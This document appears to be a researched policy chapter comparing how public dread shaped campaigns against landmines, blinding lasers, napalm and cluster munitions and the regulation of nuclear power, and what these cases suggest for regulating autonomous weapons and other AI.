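The campaign against landmines turned weapons that officers had discussed as equipment into a humanitarian question. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova, 2018) examines how non-governmental organisations moved such weapons out of military circles and into public debate. Campaigners used hospital data to show the scale of the problem and photographs of amputees to show who the victims were. They added up the cost of clearance, lost harvests and lifelong care. They also compared mines with chemical and nuclear weapons, which already had a terrible reputation, on the grounds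 that all of them kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control.

The political scientist Richard Price argued in 1998 that these moves reversed the burden of proof, so that armies had to show they needed mines and critics no longer had to show that mines were unacceptable. The Red Cross challenged the military need for mines in 1996 by publishing a study of 26 past conflicts, which found that mines had seldom affected the outcome.

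Campaigners simplified some of the evidence by presenting civilians as the most likely victims, although some data from the period suggested otherwise. Landmines were familiar and usually struck one person at a time, so they were not an obvious source of dread. The horror came from several years of organised work to show people what mines had already done to others.

### The failure in Geneva and the Ottawa treaty

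The campaign first sought a ban through the CCW. At France's request, the UN called a review conference, which opened in Vienna in 1995 and ended in Geneva in May 1996. Because the CCW works by consensus, governments that relied on mines could block a ban, and the conference tightened the 1980 protocol instead. The revised rules were more lenient on "smart" mines, which destroy or disable themselves after a time, than on "dumb" mines, which stay live, but armies could go on using both.

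The governments that wanted a ban then pursued one outside the CCW. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines. Only states that accepted the goal of a ban had full rights in the negotiations. Other states could attend as observers, as campaigners did. If consensus failed, two-thirds of the participants could adopt a text. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried unsuccessfully to weaken the treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed it.

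Members of the Ottawa treaty may never use anti-personnel mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), they must also destroy their stockpiles, clear mined land and help victims. These obligations are about as binding as international law gets, and public horror clearly contributed to them. But public feeling probably changed little in the 19 months between the failure in Geneva and the signing in Ottawa. The procedure did change, so that states opposed to a ban could no longer block it. In return, supporters had to accept a ban that did not cover several of the largest armies.

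### Stigma

Supporters hoped that stigma would influence states outside the treaty. A weapon is stigmatized when people widely judge that a decent state does not use it, so a government that uses it loses reputation whether or not it has signed a treaty. During the review conference, the campaign published lists that shamed governments opposing a ban and praised those supporting one. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, found that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

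Some states outside the treaty have behaved as if they were partly bound by it. The United States has never joined the treaty, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, when the campaign was just starting, and was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and victim assistance in 2024. According to the campaign's annual survey, *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025), 12 states outside the treaty still had not given up making or acquiring the mines, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively producing or developing them.

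Stigma could explain this restraint, but so could a lack of need. An army with no hostile neighbour, or with better ways to stop an attack, loses little by doing without mines. Three of the four active producers face a hostile neighbour or are fighting a war with one, and the fourth, Myanmar, is fighting a civil war. The American moratorium did not last. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Landmine survivors protested at the review conference that the treaty's members were holding in Cambodia at the time.

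Ninety-four members of the Mine Ban Treaty have finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks, though their deadlines passed in 2008 and 2010 respectively. States around the world still hold millions of these mines, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

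Landmine casualties have been rising. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) summarises the survey's latest edition, published in November 2026. The table compares that edition's figures with the previous year's.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| States bound by the treaty | 166 | 162 |
| People killed or injured in the previous calendar year | 6,279 | 6,929 |
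| Of these, in Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| Of these, in Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Civilian share of casualties | 90% | 84% |

The casualty figures include people hurt by other unexploded munitions, so they are an imperfect measure of the treaty's success. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that 1,955 of the 2025 casualties were killed. About half of the victims were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Syria's total rose largely because civilians returned to mined areas after the Assad government fell.

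### The withdrawals since 2025

Membership fell by four because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left and Lebanon joined. The five departing states gave notice in 2025. Their withdrawals took effect in 2026 and were the first in the treaty's history, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The five states cited the security situation in their region. All of them lie next to or near Russia, which has never joined the treaty and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine.

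A speaker for the survey explained at a press conference published by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, that the five states could legally withdraw because they were not at war. Ukraine is at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not allow this, since its prohibition applies "under any circumstances", and the survey found that Ukraine had also been using mines. A member therefore cannot legally leave during a war, but it can leave beforehand if it expects one.

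The departures from the Mine Ban Treaty suggest that stigma weakens when states have more to lose by respecting it. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most members had little use for mines, so their good compliance record didn't show how much they would give up for the ban. In 2025, Human Rights Watch urged other members to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. Those governments would probably have needed less prompting if the stigma had been as strong as it was in the late 1990s.

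Still, the stigma hasn't disappeared. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty, as have about 97 per cent of the states that belonged in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new production and acquisition of mines as well as new use, and it isn't yet clear whether other members will follow the five that left. The lesson for autonomous weapons is discouraging, because governments near Russia are also likely to consider drones that work without a radio link essential to their defence.

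### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them widely, and campaigners hope they will do the same with autonomous weapons. The same review conference that failed to agree on mines adopted the ban in October 1995 as a new protocol to the CCW. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness.

Since the 1960s, about 30 countries had been interested in military uses of lasers, mostly to measure distances, guide munitions and destroy the sensors of tanks. The same beam could burn the eyes of the crew. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on the medical, technical and legal questions. The doctors stressed that no treatment or artificial eye could restore sight and that blinded soldiers would need lifelong care.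 The United States at first opposed a ban and later became one of its main supporters.

Public horror played a smaller part in the ban on blinding laser weapons than in the landmine treaty. The ICRC mainly worked to persuade officials and did little to mobilise the public, although it warned officials to expect an outcry if soldiers began coming home blind. Negotiators needed no photographs of victims because nearly everyone can imagine losing their sight. The ban shows that people can find a future weapon horrifying.

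Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers, because they saw little military value in blinding enemy soldiers and the negotiators let them keep the lasers they wanted. France and Germany proposed outlawing blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain insisted on a narrower rule covering only weapons designed to blind, so a laser that destroys a tank's sights and happens to blind its gunner remains legal. An equally narrow rule on autonomous weapons might prohibit machines built to hunt civilians and leave almost every real system unaffected.

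### Napalm and cluster munitions

Neither case shows whether horror at one weapon draws attention away from another. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) comes closest to testing this. Rosert asked why the CCW restricted napalm in 1980 but left out cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The two weapons were alike in most ways that might explain the difference. Both caused dreadful wounds and long-term disability, American forces used both on a huge scale in Vietnam, and diplomats discussed both in the same meetings.

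Rosert coded passages about the two weapons in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from January 1945 to October 1980, along with records of the Red Cross conferences and UN bodies that dealt with them, and napalm ranked higher on every measure.

| What Rosert counted | Napalm as a multiple of cluster munitions |
|---|---|
| Attention in the two newspapers | 7.3 |
| Protests and other public action against the weapon | 14 |
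| Statements blaming those who used, made or sold it | 8 |
| Attention in UN General Assembly debates | 20.6 |
| Attention at the expert talks, first session | 5.8 |
| Attention at the expert talks, second session | 2.6 |
| Attention at the expert talks, 1976 session | 4.4 |

Public opposition to napalm began during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. Newspapers mentioned napalm almost daily in routine war reports, but for about a year nobody in Rosert's sources publicly blamed its users. Then an article described in detail a person burned by napalm, and letters, church statements and resolutions followed. The issue faded after the war but returned easily during the Vietnam War. Between 1967 and 1970, reports of protests against napalm outnumbered reports of its use in battle. The newspapers never mentioned cluster munitions in their accounts of anti-war demonstrations.

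Campaigns also create attention, so the order of events matters. For both napalm and cluster munitions, attention rose first and protest came later, which supports Rosert's view that attention helped to cause the protest. The weapons' own qualities contributed too. Everyone knows what fire does, while descriptions of cluster munitions rarely mentioned specific injuries. Speakers and writers often linked napalm with fear, but linked cluster munitions with it only twice in 35 years of records. Dread in the everyday sense thus helps to explain why napalm became a public cause and cluster munitions did not.

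Successive UN secretaries-general followed the public in taking up napalm and ignoring cluster munitions, and one of their reports, in 1972, dealt with napalm alone. The Red Cross depended less on headlines and examined both. In the 1970s Sweden and six other states proposed banning both weapons, and the attention gap at the expert talks then narrowed from 5.8 to 2.6. But the cluster munition proposal met resistance, and delegates turned to subjects on which they expected to agree.

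When the formal negotiations began in 1978, only Mexico still proposed a ban on cluster munitions. Delegates had several drafts on napalm to settle, and no working group took up cluster munitions. Rosert concludes that delegates had no capacity left to revive the issue. The public had largely stopped protesting by then, but delegates still felt that it expected a result on napalm. One said that an agreement without it would look like a fire brigade that "had forgotten to bring the hose-pipe". The United States gave way on napalm in the last days, and the Soviet Union did so with it.

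### How strong the evidence for crowding out is

Napalm got more newspaper coverage than cluster munitions, but the figures do not show that it drew attention away from them. Coverage of both rose during the Vietnam War, whereas coverage of one should have fallen as the other rose if they had competed for a fixed amount of space. Some of the anger at the war extended to both weapons, though far more to napalm.

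The talks offer better evidence. Between the second session and the 1976 session, attention to napalm rose by more than half, while attention to cluster munitions declined slightly. The published ratio of napalm's attention to that of cluster munitions rose from 2.6 to 4.4, a factor of about 1.7. If attention to napalm had risen by a factor of exactly 1.5, attention to cluster munitions would have fallen to about 1.5 ÷ 1.7, or 0.88, of its earlier level. Because napalm's rise was larger than that, cluster munitions lost at most about an eighth of their attention. The larger displacement came later, when the only negotiators who could have dealt with both weapons were occupied with drafting the napalm rules.

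Governments resisted a ban on cluster munitions before delegates ran out of time, so the proposal might have failed even with nothing else on the agenda. Rosert can reply that governments also resisted the restrictions on napalm but gave way under pressure from a public that had been hearing about it for years. Her two cases cannot fully separate the effect of government resistance from that of limited attention. She claims only that attention was a necessary part of the explanation, and she expects it to matter most for ethical issues that outsiders press on reluctant governments.

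Rules on one weapon may also crowd out rules on others. In her dissertation, summarised in HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, Rosert argues that the rules on incendiary weapons and later on landmines delayed a ban on cluster munitions. She borrowed the idea of a permissive effect from Nina Tannenwald's work on the nuclear taboo. When governments single out one weapon as unacceptable, others can look acceptable by comparison. By the same reasoning, a ban on fully autonomous weapons might make software that only suggests targets look harmless, whatever it does in practice.

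A treaty banned cluster munitions in 2008. The CCW had failed to agree on a ban in 2006, and Norway then led separate negotiations modelled on Canada's landmine talks. MAG (2026) regards the landmine treaty as the inspiration, and campaigners had called cluster munitions "de facto landmines" because many of the small bombs fail to explode until someone touches them. The landmine treaty may have delayed a ban on cluster munitions and later helped to bring it about. Drawing on interviews and his own observation of the process, Borrie (2012) argues in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* that the 2008 treaty is hard to understand through theories in which states simply pursue fixed material interests.

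The delay still lasted 28 years, during which armies kept using the weapon. The treaty's effect on armies is also uncertain. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, calls cluster munitions potentially the clearest example of a gap between what the law prohibits and what the armed forces that must most often apply it consider appropriate.

### Whether the landmine model fits autonomous weapons

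The campaign against killer robots at first repeated the argument that had worked against mines and cluster munitions, that the weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that this argument can backfire, because autonomous weapons would become acceptable once they could tell the difference. Sauer supports regulation and belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that helped found the campaign. The drone experiment supports their warning, since a modestly better safety record won over most participants.

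In 2021 the same two researchers compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers and found three further mismatches. First, the campaign has no victims with a characteristic injury to show. Mines take off legs and lasers blind, but an autonomous weapon would wound people in the same way as any other drone or missile.

Second, autonomy is a function, not a type of object. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update may turn one into the other. Negotiators therefore cannot list forbidden weapons as easily as they could for mines, and campaigners have no clear category of weapon to stigmatize. The name "killer robots" makes the problem easy to explain, but it also sounds like science fiction, which lets opponents call the talks premature.

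Third, armed forces expect large benefits from autonomous weapons. These weapons need fewer people, react faster than any human operator and can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Armies had shown little interest in blinding lasers. They valued mines, but campaigners could cite past wars to argue that mines achieved little. No comparable record yet exists for autonomous weapons.

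Rosert and Sauer still supported a treaty. They recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity instead of accuracy, ask for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapons, and press the CCW to vote by majority. They thought it was too early to leave the CCW talks in Geneva because only about 30 states openly supported a ban at the time and no government had taken the leading role that Canada had on mines. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer argues that a binding duty of human control is difficult to negotiate but feasible.

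The landmine treaty defines a mine by its function, specifically how a person sets it off. Members may use a Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, if a soldier triggers it, but not if a tripwire does. Inspectors cannot tell from the weapon's shape how it will be triggered, and members have accepted this for decades. The treaty is therefore a precedent for regulating weapons by function, though verification would be harder with software.

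The ban on blinding lasers shows that negotiators can act before there are victims if the harm is easy to imagine, and the experiment with stories about AI risks suggests something similar. But dignity may be a weaker substitute for accuracy as an argument against autonomous weapons than Rosert and Sauer hoped, since most Americans in one of the drone surveys saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a human.

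World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW in Geneva after a single failure, while the killer robots campaign stayed through two review cycles spanning ten years, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaving earlier might have produced a treaty sooner, but probably one without the armies most likely to use the weapons. Campaigners have begun to revise the model. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, collects their advice on messages, partners and targets for a period when governments are less receptive, and recommends keeping the model's basic principles.

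### How campaigns choose their issues

Rosert and Sauer ask which features make a weapon easy to ban. Charli Carpenter studies an earlier step, the choice of which weapons to campaign against. In her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she uses the killer robots campaign as one of her cases to examine why some issues attract global attention and others do not. She introduces the book in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*.

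"Gatekeepers" are central to her answer. These are a few large organisations whose support signals to governments and smaller groups that an issue is serious. For weapons, they are chiefly the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Governments negotiated on landmines after both organisations took up the issue. Both gave little attention to depleted uranium, a dense metal in armour-piercing shells that some people blame for illness, and no comparable negotiations followed.

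Autonomous weapons fit this account well. Scholars had warned about them for years, and in 2009 some of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, with little political effect. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and within about two years the CCW was discussing it. The weapons had not become much more frightening in the meantime. Carpenter found in her surveys that the name "killer robots" had not frightened people into opposing them. She wrote on Duck of Minerva that campaigners were "channeling popular concern", and that they had chosen the label mainly to interest the media, which seemed to have worked.

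Public unease about autonomous weapons existed before 2012, but policymakers responded only after a gatekeeper adopted the issue, which complicates the idea that dread sets the agenda. Rosert would add that gatekeepers prefer issues that already have public attention, because they expect a better chance of success. Rosert's account is compatible with Carpenter's, but they imply different first steps for a campaigner with a neglected issue. On Carpenter's account, the campaigner should first approach a gatekeeper such as Human Rights Watch, while on Rosert's they should first seek newspaper coverage.

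Other research on disarmament groups finds that staff move between organisations and steer each one towards issues that fit their expertise. This helps explain why people who had worked on landmines and cluster munitions later worked on autonomous weapons using the same methods. It also suggests that work on autonomous weapons takes these specialists' time mainly from other disarmament causes, such as depleted uranium and mine clearance.

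## Nuclear power: how a dreaded technology was regulated

Campaigners against landmines won the rules they wanted for a weapon. Fear of nuclear weapons also spread to the civilian industry built on the same science, much as fear of autonomous weapons might spread to other uses of AI. Governments came to regulate reactors far more strictly than the coal plants that competed with them, and economists have since tried to estimate how much money the stricter rules cost and how many deaths they led to.

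### From the bomb to the reactor

Fear of nuclear energy predates the atomic bomb. In *Images of nuclear energy*, the historian Spencer Weart begins his account in 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that radioactivity turns one element into another. Soddy soon warned that whoever released the energy in atoms could destroy the earth. Until the 1940s this worry stayed mostly in science fiction. The public knew radium as a medicine, and by 1930 about 100 patent remedies contained it. After Hiroshima, atomic scientists deliberately spread frightening images in the hope of preventing another war. A group at Los Alamos sent the mayors of 42 cities lumps of sand fused by the first test explosion.

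People began to fear radiation itself in the mid-1950s, after dust from a hydrogen bomb test killed a Japanese fisherman and mothers started worrying about radioactive strontium in milk. Protests helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Testing continued underground, and the protests died away. Weart thinks fear of fallout had largely stood in for fear of nuclear war, which the treaty did little to prevent. So public dread contributed to a binding rule, but the rule dealt with the visible problem of fallout and did not stop the arms race.

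By about 1970 the image of radiation as the worst kind of pollution had become attached to civilian reactors and their waste. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made this easier because it built bombs while also promoting and regulating reactors, and it had a reputation for secrecy. Weart's evidence comes from films, newspapers and speeches, which can show when an image spread but not how many people opposed a reactor because of it. A *Physics Today* review of his later book, *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, questions whether images are the main link between bombs and reactors. Power reactors do produce plutonium, and plants that enrich reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for bombs.

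### The turn around 1970

Baumgartner and Jones made American nuclear power a leading example of their theory of sudden policy change. In the 1950s a small group of specialists controlled nuclear policy and most press coverage was favourable. Coverage then turned critical and more congressional committees held hearings. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes the old arrangement as a triangle of electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and explains how outsiders broke it up.

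In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to write its own environmental impact statements and could not limit them to radiation. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. In 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core in an accident. The hearings lasted a year and a half and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The AEC applied the resulting standards even to reactors it had already licensed. At the hearings, the AEC was also accused of silencing doubters on its staff. Congress split up the agency, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, and abolished the Joint Committee two years later.

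According to Benson's figures, construction permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling took 14 months on average, while applications pending at the time took 40 months and later ones took 33. The average review for an operating licence rose from 21 months to 46 for plants affected by the ruling. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain all of the increase.

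Most of this happened while polls still found majorities in favour of building more reactors. Organised opponents, judges applying a general environmental law, and engineers who were unsure about safety changed the rules. In a 1979 study that Benson summarises, Linda Cohen found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of opponents' 103 substantive objections. Yet hearings with objections about accidents took about 11 months longer, with a standard error of 3.5 months. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's uncertainty about safety. Benson also found that operating licences took 9 per cent longer where state government participation was one standard deviation higher.

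### What each accident changed

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led the NRC to pause licensing until February 1980. It then introduced hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already operating or half built. But in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Utilities had overestimated demand for electricity, and interest rates were high. According to the energy economist Davis, the NRC received no new reactor application for almost three decades, until September 2007.

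The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 led to new international law. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and a convention on reactor safety followed in 1994. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country's last reactors later closed. In Germany, where fallout reached much of the country, a coalition including the Green Party took office in 1998 and negotiated an end to nuclear power by about 2022.

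A later government had just extended the life of Germany's reactors when a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. About 250,000 Germans protested, eight older reactors went offline within days, and by May the government had returned to the 2022 deadline for closing them all. This fits Birkland's finding that disasters have most effect where a proposal is already waiting. After the same accident, Japan gradually shut all its reactors, set up a new regulator and wrote stricter standards for earthquakes and tsunamis, while American regulators kept their plants open and ordered extra emergency equipment.

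### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers usually compare the safety of energy sources by dividing the deaths they cause by the electricity they produce. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson published European estimates in *The Lancet*. The table gives deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Accidents | Pollution and other long-term effects |
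|---|---|---|
| Lignite (brown coal) | 0.12 | 32.6 |
| Coal | 0.12 | 24.5 |
| Oil | 0.03 | 18.4 |
| Gas | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Accident death counts come from historical records. For pollution deaths, researchers model how a typical plant's emissions spread, then multiply the number of people exposed by the extra death rate that epidemiologists associate with that exposure. This method estimates a total without identifying individual victims, and any error in the assumed link between fine particles and death causes a proportional error in the coal figure.

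Nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated in 2006 that the accident would eventually cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe. Adding roughly 2,300 deaths linked to the evacuation around Fukushima gives 18,300. Reactors had generated about 97,000 terawatt-hours worldwide by the early 2020s, which works out to 0.19 deaths per terawatt-hour, about 130 times less than coal. Chernobyl's true toll would have to be more than a hundred times the agency's estimate for nuclear power to match coal.

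Nuclear power's average death rate over past decades does not account for possible accidents worse than any so far, which many lay people had in mind when they ranked its risk far higher than experts did. The average also comes from reactors that operated under strict rules, so it cannot show how safe they would have been without those rules.

### What closing reactors cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, asked what would have happened had Germany's reactors kept running. They collected hourly data on power plants, demand, fuel prices, and wind and solar output, and trained a machine learning algorithm to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They then ran it with the closures and without them. In simplified form:

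yearly cost = extra cost of producing or importing power + sum over fossil plants of (extra output × pollution damage per unit)

Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. This first version put the cost at 12 billion dollars a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths due to air pollution. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020) reported 1,100 additional deaths a year. Dividing the cost of the deaths by their number gives at least 7.6 million dollars per death, so the total depends heavily on a value that economists infer from how much people pay to reduce small risks.

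The published version, by Jarvis and colleagues in 2022, lowered the estimated cost to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, which is a reason for caution about the earlier death toll too. The result depends on the algorithm's estimate of how the electricity market would have worked if Germany had kept its reactors open. The researchers had to allow for the possibility that Germany built wind and solar plants faster because it was closing reactors.

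The closures also removed the risk of a major operating accident at those reactors. If such an accident would cost 300 billion euros, closures costing 3 to 8 billion euros a year would pay for themselves only if they prevented a yearly accident risk of 1 to 2.7 per cent. Past accidents suggest a rate of about one severe release per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or 0.1 per cent a year for ten reactors. On those rough numbers, the policy cost at least ten times what it saved in accidents, though it also left less waste to store.

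In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported phasing out nuclear power. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that people can easily picture a reactor accident, and many Germans remember Chernobyl, while a death from dirty air is hard to trace to a particular chimney. The same contrast may apply to AI, where a drone strike has an obvious cause but the harm from a biased lending model may not.

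In Japan, closing reactors after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices, and raised them more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much households cut consumption as prices rose, and how much deadlier cold weather then became. For 21 large cities, with a little over a quarter of the population, they calculated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. Officials had by then attributed roughly 1,200 deaths to the evacuation and none directly to radiation.

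The comparison assumes that nothing else made winters deadlier in the regions where prices rose most. *Energy Saving May Kill* found a separate effect in summer. The Japanese government had set electricity-saving targets that differed by region, and deaths rose where its campaigns asked for larger savings, mainly on very hot days when people used less air conditioning. The two studies cover overlapping years and related behaviour, so their death tolls can't simply be added. Both attribute deaths to the response to the accident, and the evacuation deaths are attributed to it too.

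### How much safety rules raised the price of reactors

Rising costs limited the number of new reactors more than any ban did. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase came from safety rules.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, gathered costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They argued that earlier work had relied too heavily on the United States and France, and that nuclear technology does not inherently grow more expensive. American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. Part of this gap may come from selection, because projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in 1979.

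Koomey and his co-authors objected that the data were not public, and that among the countries studied only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern period, based on figures from its own nuclear utility. They also rejected the use of "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. If a utility spends evenly and pays 8 per cent interest, this adds about 23 per cent to the bill over five years of construction and about 68 per cent over twelve, so delay raises the cost even if the plant uses no more concrete. *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007), by Koomey and Hultman, had compared the cost of the electricity that 99 American reactors delivered. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics were mixing up different measures of cost and learning.

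Both sides measured total costs, whereas *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined what the money was spent on. Engineers usually expect a technology to become cheaper by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time total capacity doubles. For 107 American plants the rate was minus 115 per cent, meaning that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Among four standard designs that were built repeatedly, the first plant was the cheapest in three.

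Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to the government database behind these figures, the causes were multiplying safety rules, but also rework, design changes during construction and low morale. The researchers then looked more closely at the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident.

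The method uses logarithms to split a rise in cost between the variables that changed. If a wall becomes twice as thick while the price of steel falls by a fifth, the wall's cost rises from 1 to 1.6. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and that of 0.8 is −0.22, which sum to 0.47. Thickness therefore accounts for 0.69 ÷ 0.47 of the 0.6 increase, or +0.88, and the cheaper steel for −0.28.

That step is arithmetic, but deciding why a wall got thicker or why workers poured concrete more slowly takes judgement. The researchers attributed about 30 per cent of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff directly interfering with work on site, about 30 per cent to research and redesign, and the rest to worsening performance, such as crews waiting for tools. The safety share is a minimum, since the redesign also had safety goals and regulation may have indirectly caused some of the poor performance. It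 also applies to only one building, which made up just 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

Ted Nordhaus's Breakthrough Institute essay *It's the Regulation, Stupid* counts much more of the cost as regulatory. Nordhaus argues that the main expense comes from the design itself. The newest French model has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per unit of capacity as any earlier commercial reactor. He says reactors finished after the Calvert Cliffs rules took effect cost about 25 per cent more than earlier ones, but accepts that inflation and a fragmented industry contributed to higher costs.

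France faced the same physics as the United States, and its regulators learned from the same accidents. But *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American think tank AEI, shows that French costs rose much less, while American construction times reached 13 to 17 years. France had a single state utility and gave local opponents fewer ways to intervene. Institutions therefore seem to explain a good part of how much a given fear raised costs.

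### Testing the claim of over-regulation

Dread led to over-regulation only if fear produced the rules and the rules were stricter than the danger justified. Higher costs alone do not prove either condition.

Public fear clearly sped up the response to Three Mile Island, and in Germany protests changed policy within weeks. The American shift in the early 1970s is weaker evidence of fear's influence, because it came before most people opposed reactors. Weart would answer that activists and judges had absorbed the same images as everyone else. That may be true, but it is nearly impossible to test, and the regulator's uncertainty about emergency cooling was technical.

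Nordhaus argues that the rules adopted after Three Mile Island added very little safety, because the accident had no detectable effect on public health even without them. People living within 50 miles received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose of a chest X-ray. Supporters of strict rules can reply that regulators had required the plant's containment building, which held, whereas Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable structure.

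Benson tested more directly whether scrutiny made reactors safer. Reactors that spent 1 per cent longer under review for an operating licence later reported 0.4 per cent fewer safety incidents a month, after he adjusted for technical features, age and other conditions. If that relation held across the whole range, going from 21 to 46 months of review would correspond to about 27 per cent fewer incidents (1 − (46 ÷ 21)^−0.4). Benson warns that his method cannot prove that longer reviews caused the difference. The incidents were also minor and may not predict meltdowns.

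Some rules probably made accidents rarer, and others mainly added cost. Regulators seldom removed rules, so both kinds accumulated. The strongest evidence that regulation went too far comes from the closing of working reactors, because their construction costs were already paid and coal replaced much of their output. It is much harder to calculate whether a country should have built more reactors in 1985.

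### Strict rules for reactors, lighter ones for coal

The United States regulated coal and nuclear power differently. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new power plants but left most existing ones to looser state rules, and many old coal plants ran for decades without modern filters. Reactors had to meet safety requirements to get a licence, and after Three Mile Island the NRC required costly changes at plants that were already running.

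Regulators' attention to reactors does not seem to be why they were lenient on coal pollution. The Clean Air Act and the environmental law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling came from the same movement within about a year of each other, so concern about pollution in general strengthened both sets of rules. Different agencies also enforced them. Mining jobs and powerful defenders in Congress explain much of the leniency toward coal.

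Restricting nuclear power did harm because it made people use a deadlier source of electricity. A strict rule on one AI system could likewise push users towards a less regulated alternative. For example, a ban on autonomous drones could lead armies to rely more on artillery. Legislators could miss that effect even if they gave every risk equal time.

### Whether the dread has faded

Weart believes that fear of reactors declined after 1986. He said in Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* that much of this fear was displaced fear of nuclear war, which eased as the Cold War ended. He also argues that Chernobyl ultimately lowered concern. But few new plants followed. According to Davis, the NRC received applications for 24 reactors in the year after September 2007. Only two, at Vogtle in Georgia, have been completed. By 2020 their estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

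Public support for nuclear power has since grown further. The Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent of Americans favoured more nuclear plants in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2020. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards, and Belgium's parliament repealed the country's nuclear phase-out law. In January 2026 the company that had run Fukushima restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Germany has not reopened its nuclear plants, the last of which it closed in April 2023.

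These changes do not prove that people dread reactors less, because people may accept a technology that still frightens them if they see more benefit in it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported gas look dangerous, and concern about climate change made low-carbon power more valuable. Nuclear power still ranked second for risk in the 2013 replication of the early risk surveys. The lesson for regulation is that rules last longer than the public mood that produced them, since the 2025 orders came 46 years after Three Mile Island.

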